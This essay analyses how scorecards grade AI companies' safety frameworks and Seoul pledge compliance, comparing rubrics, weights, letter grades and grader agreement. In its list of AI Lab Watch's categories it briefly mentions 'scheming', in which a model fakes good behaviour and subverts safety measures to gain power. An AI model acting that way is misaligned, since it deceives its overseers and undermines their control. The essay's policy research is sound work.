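Suppose an invented company called Alder publishes its framework on time and in full. The framework sets a specific threshold for biological weapons, but for cyberattacks it refers only to "serious capabilities". In a single paragraph on mitigations, Alder promises to train its models to refuse dangerous requests and to keep their weights secure. It does not promise to halt.

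A grader using a maturity scale gives Alder 100% for publishing, 50% for thresholds, 25% for mitigations and 0% for halting. If the four items count equally, the average is about 44%. The table shows the scores that other methods produce from the same findings.

| Method | Published | Thresholds | Mitigations | Promise to halt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maturity scale | 100% | 50% | 25% | 0% | 44% |
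| Strict yes-or-no (only full compliance counts) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| Lenient yes-or-no (any compliance counts) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| Three levels, with half credit for "partial" | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 50% |
| Every item required | Met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Fail |

The two yes-or-no methods give Alder scores 50 points apart, so a headline such as "Alder keeps 75% of its promises" means little unless readers know how much compliance the grader required for a yes. The score also depends on the weights. If the promise to halt carries half the weight and the other items share the rest equally, Alder's score on the maturity scale falls from 44% to 29%.

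A letter grade would depend more on who gives it. Alder roughly fits the Future of Life Institute's description of a C, a basic framework that lacks clear thresholds. Under GovAI's rubric it might get a D for credibility, because Alaga and colleagues give that grade to frameworks that only partially satisfy a criterion and have major areas for improvement.

### Yes-or-no items are easy to dispute

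The best argument for yes-or-no items is that people can settle disagreements about them. If a grader gives Alder a 0 for "the framework promises to halt development", Alder can overturn the score only by pointing to that promise in the framework, which anyone can check.

Alder could much more easily dispute its 25% for mitigations. On the scale that Stelling and colleagues use, 25% means that a framework addresses a criterion "with limited information" and 50% means that it does so "with decent information". They admit that the boundary between these two levels is not always sharp, so Alder could claim that its paragraph gives decent information and nobody could prove it wrong.

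Graders will probably disagree less often about yes-or-no items, which have only one boundary, but each disagreement changes the score more. A disagreement over one of Alder's four items changes its total by 25 points, while a disagreement over whether its mitigations deserve 25% or 50% changes it by about 6.

The grader also has to decide how much is enough for a 1. On the vaguest White House promises, Wang and colleagues gave points for steps that met a "minimum viable standard for public accountability", because the White House had not specified more. That is close to the lenient method. But for red-teaming coverage, they required tests in every risk area on the White House's list, which is close to the strict method. Both choices are defensible, but a total that combines them is hard to interpret. A company could look worse than its peers only because its gaps fall on the strict items.

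A lenient item also rewards token gestures. Suppose Alder adds a sentence to its framework saying it "may consider" pausing if risks become too high. Its lenient score rises from 75% to 100%, although Alder has promised nothing. On the maturity scale, a grader might give the sentence 10%, which would raise the total from 44% to 46%.

The strict method avoids this problem but gives Alder little reason to make gradual improvements. If Alder expanded its paragraph on mitigations into five good pages with one serious gap, its strict score would still be 25%.

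### Maturity scales separate a sentence from a process

On a maturity scale, those five pages would score higher than the paragraph did. Stelling and colleagues use a scale with seven levels: 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%. A bare acknowledgement gets 10%, a structured approach with important gaps gets 50%, and only an exemplary treatment gets 100%.

On risk modelling, Meta scored 41%, xAI scored 31%, and the other ten companies scored between 4% and 29%. A yes-or-no score would have hidden which companies had done more, because a lenient grader who passed anything above zero would have given all twelve a 1, and a strict grader would have given all twelve a 0.

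Scoring in this detail takes a lot of work. Stelling and colleagues gave 780 scores, each with quotations, reasoning and suggestions for improvement, and wrote more than 100,000 words, or about 130 per score. One researcher initially scored three of the four groups of criteria, and another scored the fourth, governance. Two more researchers then reviewed all the scores. The review probably caught many inconsistencies, but the reviewers did not score the frameworks independently, so the study has no agreement rate like the one Wang and colleagues reported.

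Another weakness is that the percentages look more like measurements than they are. The levels have an obvious order, but the researchers chose the distances between them. They put the lower levels close together because they thought that separating absence from a brief mention required more precision than separating the middle levels. If they had spaced the seven levels evenly, a brief mention would be worth 17% instead of 10%, and limited information would be worth 33% instead of 25%. A framework that mentioned everything briefly would score seven percentage points higher, which matters in a study where the median score was 18%.

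### Three levels

A three-level verdict is quicker to give than a maturity score and still separates partial compliance from none. The Midas Project's tracker used one for the whole pledge, and a review of company policies conducted before the Bletchley summit used one for each practice.

But the middle level has to cover a wide range. Alder's thresholds and mitigations would both count as "partial", although the thresholds are much better. If the grader gives one verdict on the whole pledge, Alder gets the same result as a company whose only fault is a missing example in its section on thresholds.

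Giving half credit for "partial" is also a choice. A grader who thinks most partial compliance is closer to nothing than to full compliance could give it a quarter of a point, which would lower Alder's total from 50% to 38%. Reporting the verdicts as counts, such as "one met, two partly met, one missing", is often better because it avoids assuming what a partial result is worth.

### Splitting an item into smaller ones

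Graders can get much of the detail of a maturity scale while keeping yes-or-no answers if they divide a large item into several small ones. For example, a grader could replace Alder's item on thresholds with four questions:

- Does Alder set a threshold for each severe risk it identifies? Yes.
- Could independent readers agree on whether a model has crossed each threshold? No, because "serious capabilities" is too vague.
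- Does Alder explain how it chose the thresholds? No.
- Does it give a specific example of an intolerable situation? Yes.

Alder passes two of the four and gets 50% for thresholds, as it did on the maturity scale, but now it can see which points it lost and what would earn them. Suppose the grader splits mitigations the same way and Alder passes one question out of four. If each original item still carries a quarter of the weight, the total is again 44%.

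The grader has to set those weights before splitting anything into smaller questions. If all ten small questions count equally, Alder scores 40% for passing four of them. The promise to halt then falls from a quarter of the score to a tenth because it is harder to divide than a section on mitigations, although nobody decided that it mattered less.

This method suits most of the Seoul pledge, because paragraphs II and IV already consist of separate promises. It works less well for judging whether mitigations are adequate, since that depends on how the safeguards fit together. A company could pass separate questions on its filters, access controls and monitoring by describing each one, yet leave an obvious way around all of them. Some of the small questions would also be matters of degree, such as whether the company describes a safeguard "in detail". A sensible rubric would use small yes-or-no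 items wherever the clauses allow them and a maturity scale for the few remaining clauses.

### What an overall judgement can catch

A grader who gives one letter for a whole framework can consider how its parts affect each other. For example, Alder's thresholds are worth less than they seem because Alder has not promised to stop if a model crosses one and the safeguards fail. A rubric that scores the items separately still gives Alder its 50% for thresholds, but an expert who reads the whole framework can notice the problem and lower the grade.

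The drawback is that outsiders may not be able to tell why Alder got a C. An expert who cared most about the missing promise to halt and one who cared most about the thin mitigations could both have given that grade. Alaga and colleagues therefore prefer a separate grade for each of their seven criteria. They think grading all 21 indicators would often take too long and a single overall grade would lose too much detail.

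### When good governance hides a missing promise

Suppose Alder adds an excellent section on governance, and the grader gives it 100% as a fifth item. Alder's average rises from 44% to 55%, but Alder still has not promised to halt. Whether governance should make up for this depends on what the score is for.

Alder did not keep the Seoul pledge. The companies made several promises, and keeping one does not release them from another. A required minimum is therefore the right rule for judging whether a company kept the pledge, but the result should name the missing item, because a bare "fail" would put Alder in the same category as a company that published nothing.

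If the score is meant to measure how good a framework is, it seems reasonable to let strength on one item offset weakness on another. An independent board that can stop a launch may reduce risk more than a vaguely worded promise to halt. An average allows this trade-off, but it also lets a company collect points on easy items and ignore the hardest one. The grader could limit this with a cap, such as a maximum of 50% for any framework without a promise to halt. A company with full marks on Alder's other three original items would then get 50% instead of 75%.

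Alaga and colleagues suggest another solution in a footnote, which is to multiply the scores for their three categories instead of averaging them. A framework that scores 90% for effectiveness, 90% for adherence and 10% for assurance has a higher average than one that scores 60% for each (63% against 60%). But its product is lower, 0.08 against 0.22, because one very low score greatly reduces the product.

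Their formula also gives each category a weight, but these weights would have no effect on the ranking because the formula multiplies the categories together. Doubling the weight on effectiveness doubles every company's score. A grader who wanted effectiveness to count for more would have to raise that score to a power, for example by squaring it. Multiplication also makes small differences between low scores matter a lot. Raising a category from 5% to 10% doubles the total, even though graders find it difficult to tell those two scores apart.

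Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause is a real example of this problem. In the same update, the company introduced regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first, mainly because they thought dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They later became more positive, and concluded that the reports and roadmap "help compensate" for the change.

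They argue that Anthropic had three options if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It could pause and fall behind its competitors, keep the commitment and use the escape clause, or drop the commitment openly and add other measures. They consider the last the best. They had not expected Anthropic to pause in practice, so they thought less was lost than some critics did.

This is a reasonable judgement about the policy as a whole, but it would not keep Anthropic from failing a rubric with a required minimum. The new measures also differ in kind from the old promise because they do not commit the company to stop, though greater transparency may lead others to act. Anthropic describes the goals in the roadmap as "no hard commitments", and it could publish a report finding that risks are unacceptably high and still release the model.

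Letter grades seem to have allowed the trade-off. The Future of Life Institute's panel raised Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks from C+ to B- between the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions. Two reviewers had left and one had joined, so the change may partly reflect different graders.

### How far the weights can change a ranking

Meta scored 21% overall in the study by Stelling and colleagues, one point ahead of Google DeepMind. Both totals are averages of four group scores:

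| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% |

If governance is left out of the score, the two companies tie at 23.3%. If risk treatment counts twice, Google DeepMind leads by 21.6% to 21.0%. Google DeepMind leads whenever risk treatment carries more than about 34% of the weight and the other groups share the rest equally.

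A grader could easily defend such a weight, since risk treatment covers the safeguards that are supposed to prevent the harm. A grader could also defend giving more weight to risk analysis, which would favour Meta, because safeguards are of limited use if nobody knows when to apply them. The published group scores are rounded to whole percentages, so differences of less than a point may not be real. The data do not show which of the two frameworks is better.

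Other parts of the ranking are much more secure. OpenAI scored higher than nine of the other eleven companies in all four groups, so no choice of weights could put any of the nine ahead of it. The other two, Anthropic and G42, scored higher than OpenAI on governance. Graders could publish this check with every ranking, since it takes a few minutes and shows which results depend on the grader's priorities.

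Weights within the groups are harder to see. In the Future of Life Institute's (2025) July table of SaferAI's ratings, risk identification carries 25% of the total score. The search for unknown risks carries 20% of that group, and the part of the search done by third parties carries 30% of that. Whether those third parties have the right expertise accounts for a third of the third-party part, or about 0.5% of the total. Covering the known risks in the research literature is worth ten times as much.

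Small weights are unavoidable in a rubric with 65 criteria. But they let a company drop an important practice with almost no effect on its total score, so graders should report such changes separately.

### What letters add and hide

A letter grade can show whether the grader thinks the result is good enough. In GovAI's rubric, for example, a C means that the company's effort falls just short of what the stakes require. A score of 44% doesn't show this unless the grader explains what a good score would be.

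A letter grade that only labels a range of averages adds no judgement and hides some of the detail. In the Future of Life Institute's index, OpenAI's overall score was 2.31 in Winter 2025, just above the 2.3 cut-off for a C+. In the next edition it was 2.28, and the institute showed a C with a downward arrow. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, and Alibaba Cloud's fell from 0.98 to 0.87, but both kept their letters and got no arrow.

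Letter grades can also hide large gaps between scores. In Winter 2025, Anthropic (2.67) and OpenAI (2.31) both got a C+, while Google DeepMind got a C, even though its score was closer to OpenAI's than OpenAI's was to Anthropic's. The institute publishes the number next to the letter, which largely solves this problem for readers who look at both.

Two graders can score the same policy very differently without either making a mistake. In Winter 2025 the institute's panel gave Anthropic's safety framework a C+. Stelling and colleagues gave the same version 34%, which would be an F on the usual American grading scale. Their benchmark comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices. They call it aspirational and say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their score is also an average, so every practice that Anthropic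 left out lowers it, while a reviewer on the panel can give an omission little weight.

No formula can reliably convert one scale into the other. The panel also gave Google DeepMind's framework a C+ and Meta's a D+, although Stelling and colleagues scored them at 20% and 21%. Percentages from different rubrics are no easier to compare. Alder's 44% is higher than any company's score in the SaferAI study only because Alder's rubric has four items, one of which is publishing a document.

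### Describing policies without scoring them

Graders can avoid many of these choices by not giving scores. For each of nine elements, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes the relevant passages from companies' policies, often with page numbers. It also quotes related passages from the EU's code of practice and California's SB 53. It gives no grades, weights or ranking. On its index of company policies, METR says it hopes that making the documents accessible will enable "more dialogue, comparison, and critique".

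The quotations show differences that a score would obscure. Under capability thresholds, for example, METR quotes Meta's promise to stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. It also quotes Amazon's promise that its development team will "apply appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a threshold. Both companies have thresholds, but only Meta's passage specifies what happens if safeguards fail. Because METR quotes the companies' own words, they also have no grader's judgment to dispute.

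METR still had to choose the nine elements, and it includes a table of which policies contain each one. Counting each element as present or absent turns that table into a lenient yes-or-no rubric, on which the twelve policies score 89 out of a possible 108, or 82%. METR does not calculate this total, which, like any lenient score, would give full credit for an element that a policy covers with only a token sentence.

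The main drawback of METR's approach is that readers have to compare long passages of technical prose and decide for themselves which policy is better. Few journalists or customers will do this, and a page of quotations is unlikely to put much pressure on a company. Descriptions also go out of date, as METR's December 2025 entry on Anthropic's conditions for halting did in February 2026. But the edition gives the version number of Anthropic's policy, so a careful reader can tell that the entry is old.

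Graders can provide both scores and quotations. Stelling and colleagues publish the passages behind each of their 780 scores, so a reader who disagrees with a score can reread the company's words and assign a different score.

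## Whether the scores measure safety or documents

In SaferAI's study, Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic also built Mythos, a model that found thousands of unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks on them without human guidance. Cohere has built nothing comparable. It is very unlikely that Cohere is the most dangerous of the twelve companies and Anthropic the least, as the scores would imply if they ranked danger.

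SaferAI doesn't claim to measure danger, but it is a short step from "best score" to "safest company". The underlying issue is **construct validity**, the degree to which a score measures the thing people take it to measure. A score for an AI company could measure any of four things:

- **Compliance:** whether the company kept its pledge.
- **Framework quality:** whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it.
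- **Conduct:** what the company does, whether or not it has written it down.
- **Risk:** how likely the company's models are to cause severe harm.

None of the five rubrics combines capabilities with precautions, though risk depends on both. A company could follow an excellent framework and still pose more risk than any other because its models are the most capable. A company with weak models could pose little risk even if it published a poor framework and ignored it.

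| Rubric | Compliance | Framework quality | Conduct | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's study | No | Yes, judged by what the framework contains | No | No |
| White House rubric | Yes, for the White House pledge | No | Only what companies disclose | No |
| AI Safety Index | One indicator of 37 | One domain of six | Yes, in several domains | Only in part, through safety benchmarks and known incidents |
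| GovAI rubric | No | Yes | Whether the company is likely to follow its framework | No |
| The Midas Project's tracker | Yes, in the verdict | Yes, in the letter grade | Some, in the letter grade | No |

The AI Safety Index has the broadest scope, so its overall grade is the hardest to interpret. A C could mean good promises and poor conduct, or the reverse. The Future of Life Institute itself warns that at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Yet each company's published safety framework accounts for a sixth of its grade.

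### Do graders agree?

If two people apply the same rubric to the same framework and get different scores, the scores partly measure the graders. Wang and colleagues' two graders agreed on about three quarters of their yes-or-no scores for the White House pledge. There is no comparable figure for the rubrics that grade frameworks. Nobody appears to have published GovAI grades for a real framework, Johnston seems to have graded the Seoul signatories without a second grader, and the Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential.

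Stelling and colleagues reviewed their scores and "iterated until disagreements were minimal", but readers can't tell how often the researchers disagreed at first, or by how much.

The paper's main table and its discussion give governance scores that differ by one to four percentage points for five companies, probably because the team revised some scores and did not update every passage. OpenAI, for instance, has 35% in the table and 39% in the discussion. With 39%, its overall score would tie with Anthropic's at 34.25%, based on the rounded figures. G42's score for internal audits also differs, from 25% in one passage to 10% in another.

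These gaps are small compared with the distance between Anthropic and Cohere, so they don't undermine the overall pattern, but they do suggest that a lead of one or two points deserves little weight.

A second team could measure agreement properly with fairly little work by scoring a random sample of 100 of the study's 780 items without seeing the original scores. The team would have to read the full frameworks, not just the quotations that SaferAI selected, because finding the relevant passages is part of the grading.

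Even perfect agreement between graders would show only that they apply the rubric consistently. Two graders could both give a framework credit for having a threshold when that threshold is far too high.

### Do the scorecards agree with one another?

AI Lab Watch is a useful comparison because it mostly covers what companies do. Zach Stein-Perlman, who also checked the Seoul pledge on its first day, built it alone and stopped maintaining it in September 2025. AI Lab Watch (2025) has seven weighted categories:

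- risk assessment, such as tests for dangerous capabilities (27%)
- preparing for "scheming", in which a model fakes good behaviour and subverts safety measures to gain power (21%)
- safety research and help for outside researchers (14%)
- preventing catastrophic misuse (12%)
- preparing to protect model weights and code from the most capable attackers (12%)
- sharing information about risks and incidents (8%)
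- planning for the possibility that dangerous capabilities arrive soon (6%)

The table compares the five companies that appear in all three scorecards. The rankings in brackets are among these five only.

| Company | SaferAI's study | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% (1st) | 27% (1st) | 2.66 (1st) |
| OpenAI | 33% (2nd) | 17% (3rd) | 2.28 (2nd) |
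| Google DeepMind | 20% (4th) | 21% (2nd) | 2.01 (3rd) |
| Meta | 21% (3rd) | 5% (4th) | 1.32 (4th) |
| xAI | 16% (5th) | 3% (5th) | 0.65 (5th) |

The Future of Life Institute, SaferAI and AI Lab Watch all rank Anthropic first and xAI last. This agreement is some evidence that the scores reflect real differences between the companies, but the scores are not independent, because the Future of Life Institute takes its framework indicators from SaferAI and draws on AI Lab Watch's list of safety research.

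The clearest disagreement is over Meta and Google DeepMind, which are one point apart in SaferAI's study and 16 points apart on AI Lab Watch. (SaferAI cites a score of 20% for Google DeepMind, one point below the July 2025 figure.) Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scope, because they read only the frameworks. Google DeepMind's framework has more discretionary wording than Meta's; for example, its safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary".

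AI Lab Watch's published weights make it possible to check this explanation. Risk assessment, on which Google DeepMind scored 29% and Meta 1%, accounts for about 7.6 points of the 16-point gap, and safety research accounts for another 3.9. Together they make up about 70% of the gap, and Meta did not lead in any of the other five categories. These figures mostly support the explanation. Meta's written framework looked better than Google DeepMind's, but its public evidence of testing was much more limited.

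Scope can't explain everything, though. The Future of Life Institute's panel scores frameworks as a separate domain, using SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, yet it placed Google DeepMind above Meta in that domain in the last two editions. In the Winter 2025 edition, the institute credited Meta with the only outcome-based thresholds, but said that Meta had set the trigger for mitigation too high and left it unclear who makes decisions.

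Stelling and colleagues noticed a similar problem in Meta's threshold, which applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Meta could therefore argue that a dangerous model doesn't cross the threshold because a competitor's model offers the same help. The two groups saw much the same weakness but ranked the companies differently. An expert who gives one overall grade can treat a badly placed threshold as a serious flaw, while a company scored on 65 criteria can lose some points for it and make them up elsewhere.

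Stein-Perlman wrote on the site that he endorses "the words more than the numbers", and in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* he described the scorecard as mostly a collection of information. When a reader asked why the site had so many numbers, someone who had worked on its design said the numbers help people find the interesting parts of what would otherwise be a huge amount of prose.

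That is a sensible use of numbers, but it doesn't explain what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, which another reader wanted to know. SaferAI answers this better for individual criteria, since each level on its scale has a written description. But no description fits an average of 21% across 65 criteria, because companies can reach it in many different ways.

### Credit for what is on the page

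Stelling and colleagues list "We Assess Presence of Commitments, Not Quality" among their limitations. They check whether a framework describes a process, not whether the company has designed it well. A company can therefore earn credit for a threshold that is too high, or for promising outside audits even if it chooses auditors who lack expertise or independence. To detect either problem, graders would need internal documents and data on whether the safeguards work.

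Besides checking whether content is present, Stelling and colleagues mark down vague wording and reward detail, but they are still judging the text. Amazon got the highest score for security measures, 74%, largely for nearly three pages of description that name specific encryption standards. Naver and xAI got 0%. Amazon may well have the best security of the three, given its experience in cloud computing, but a grader who reads only the frameworks can't tell whether its security is better or just described in more detail.

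The problem is worse for criteria about culture. For "tone from the top", meaning leaders' public commitment to managing risk, xAI scored 50% and Google DeepMind scored 10%. The evidence for xAI included a statement in its framework that it "seriously considers safety and security" and some passages acknowledging the dangers of AI. The Future of Life Institute later reported that it had found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. A statement about taking safety seriously requires little effort to write, so it is weak evidence of culture however clearly it is worded.

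Stelling and colleagues calculate that companies could raise their scores greatly by adopting one another's best practices. They suggest that this could substantially improve safety, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction". The assumption is plausible, since a company that plans for an emergency is probably better prepared for one, but they don't test it.

### Do scores predict conduct?

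The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades frameworks separately from the tests that companies have carried out (Risk Assessment) and from results such as benchmark scores and known incidents (Current Harms), which allows a rough check of whether framework scores measure safety or documents.

| Company | Safety Frameworks | Risk Assessment | Current Harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | B- |
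| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | C- | D+ | D- |
| xAI | D | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The companies rank in nearly the same order on framework grades and testing grades, although OpenAI did slightly better than Anthropic on Risk Assessment despite its lower framework grade. Framework grades match Current Harms grades less closely. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no framework, did better on Current Harms than Meta and xAI, which have one.

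The first result is weaker evidence than it looks. Reviewers on the same panel graded both domains, so their general opinion of a company could have influenced both grades. Companies that publish a lot also tend to score well in both, because reviewers can credit only the tests they know about. Current Harms mostly covers everyday problems, so the mismatch there doesn't show that frameworks fail to reduce catastrophic risks.

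Individual cases can show how a company can score well and still act poorly. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had promised in its draft framework to share evaluation results. The draft also contained capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cybersecurity. The final version, published the next month, no longer included them.

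xAI's overall score of 16% was among the lower ones, so a reader who treated it as a warning would have been right. But on the criterion closest to the broken promise, public disclosure of risk assessments, xAI scored 75%, tied for the highest of the twelve companies. Stelling and colleagues gave that score for the August framework, after the release of Grok 4. By their rules this was correct, because they were grading what xAI had written and not whether it had kept an earlier promise. Someone who wanted to know whether xAI would publish its next evaluation would have learned more from the missing model card.

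### What a grader with inside access found

The second case is Anthropic, which ranks highest in all three scorecards. Its threshold for automated research depends partly on whether AI progress has doubled in speed, a question the company addressed in its August *Risk Report* (2026).

In its published version, Anthropic described the boost from AI as significant but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version. Its central estimate there was just below a doubling. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the boost was more than a doubling.

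For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR read the private version of the report, saw other internal data and interviewed staff. It calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. After reading her colleagues' findings, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

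A grader with only the public report would have seen a company doing almost everything right. Anthropic had a numerical threshold, checked its models against it, and published the result. The grader could not have known that the private estimate was so close to the limit, or how uncertain Anthropic was about it.

The disagreement is fairly narrow. The public sentence was defensible if one trusts the estimate of 1.97, which is below two. METR's own figure is very uncertain. Most of its team thought that by October, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The problem is that the public sentence sounded precise and gave readers more confidence than Anthropic had.

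Anthropic also deserves credit for how outsiders learned of the errors: it gave METR access and allowed it to publish its main conclusions. Other companies may have made larger errors in reports that no outsider has checked against internal data. A rubric that simply deducted points for a critical review would therefore discourage companies from inviting outside reviewers.

Inside access also doesn't let the public check everything. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. Readers can see METR's conclusions, but they have to trust its judgement on how well the evidence supports them. A grade based on the review would measure Anthropic's conduct much better than one based on its policy, but fewer people could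 verify it.

### What grading encourages companies to write

A company can raise its score quickly by adding detailed promises to its framework, but most of the burden comes later, when it has to keep them. Stelling and colleagues recognise that public grading may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation.

This is easiest for companies whose models are far from any dangerous threshold. A company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI got the highest score on 24 of the 65 criteria. Naver, for example, tied with OpenAI at 90% for board-level oversight because its framework gives its board or risk management committee the final decision. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leading developers may have something to learn from smaller ones, or that smaller ones may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure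 to carry them out. They propose a follow-up study on whether companies with stronger commitments also have stronger documented practices, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

California can fine large frontier developers under SB 53 for violating their own frameworks, and a promise to "consider" outside testing is harder to violate than a promise to commission it every six months. A developer's lawyers may therefore prefer the vaguer wording, even though it earns a lower score. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments can create legal exposure, but argue that it is part of the accountability that frameworks should provide.

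Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and both made some of their commitments vaguer:

- **xAI** replaced "would" with "may" in several places. It also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.
- **Google DeepMind** had defined one threshold for automated research as substantially accelerating progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. The new version refers only to "historical rates". The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function".

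Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, so attributing them to the law would be a guess. The companies' scores fell on the affected criteria, which supports scoring frameworks in detail. A grader who checked only whether Google DeepMind had a threshold for automated research would have missed the change.

The two incentives may distort comparisons between companies. A small developer that SB 53 doesn't cover can earn points for ambitious promises at little legal risk, while a large one has a reason to hedge. Their scores could then differ even if they managed risk equally well.

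### SaferAI's work on G42's framework

G42 came third in SaferAI's study with 24%, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. SaferAI had also helped to write G42's framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in identical footnotes to the list of companies and the ranking, stating that SaferAI "contributed to the process of writing" the framework. They do not specify in the footnotes which parts SaferAI worked on, or whether the people who advised G42 also scored it.

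The disclosure is in the right places, but a footnote is easy to miss, and the scores table has no such note beside G42's name.

Even without favouritism, graders would probably give a high score to a framework their own organisation had helped to write, because the same ideas about good risk management would have shaped both the framework and the criteria. G42's lead over Meta and Google DeepMind comes entirely from governance. It scored 90% for having a management committee on risk, while ten of the other eleven companies scored 0%. It also scored 90% for external audits, the highest score on that criterion. In the other three groups of criteria, its scores were only slightly above the median.

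There are reasons not to dismiss the result. G42's promise of annual external audits is substantial, whoever suggested it. METR, which had no stated role in writing G42's framework, found that it contains all nine of METR's common elements. SaferAI also published the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so a sceptic can regrade G42. It would still be more informative to know whether the audits have taken place and what the auditors found.

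### Why a low score still matters

The best argument for grading documents is that outsiders can hold a company only to what it has promised. A regulator, investor or journalist usually can't see how a company makes decisions, but can compare a written commitment with a later release. Stelling and colleagues argue that a low score means the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management.

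For this purpose, low scores are more reliable than high ones. A high score shows that a company has made detailed promises, which it may not keep. If a company scores low, it has promised little, and even if its internal practices are excellent, it can abandon them without telling anyone or breaking its word.

Stelling and colleagues distinguish between frameworks that help a company develop its own risk management and frameworks that let outsiders hold it to account. They conclude that current frameworks suit internal learning better than public accountability. Vague wording and postponed decisions can be reasonable in a framework meant for internal learning, because nobody yet knows which safeguards will work best. A company that mainly wanted an internal planning document might therefore consider its low score unfair.

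The Seoul signatories have a weaker case for that complaint, because they promised to be accountable and to publish their frameworks. Written promises also make failures of conduct easier to identify. METR could compare Anthropic's research speed with a threshold because Anthropic had published one. Critics could say that xAI broke a promise by releasing Grok 4 without a model card, because xAI had made the promise in writing. If xAI had released the same model without promising anything, a low score would have been the only mark against it.
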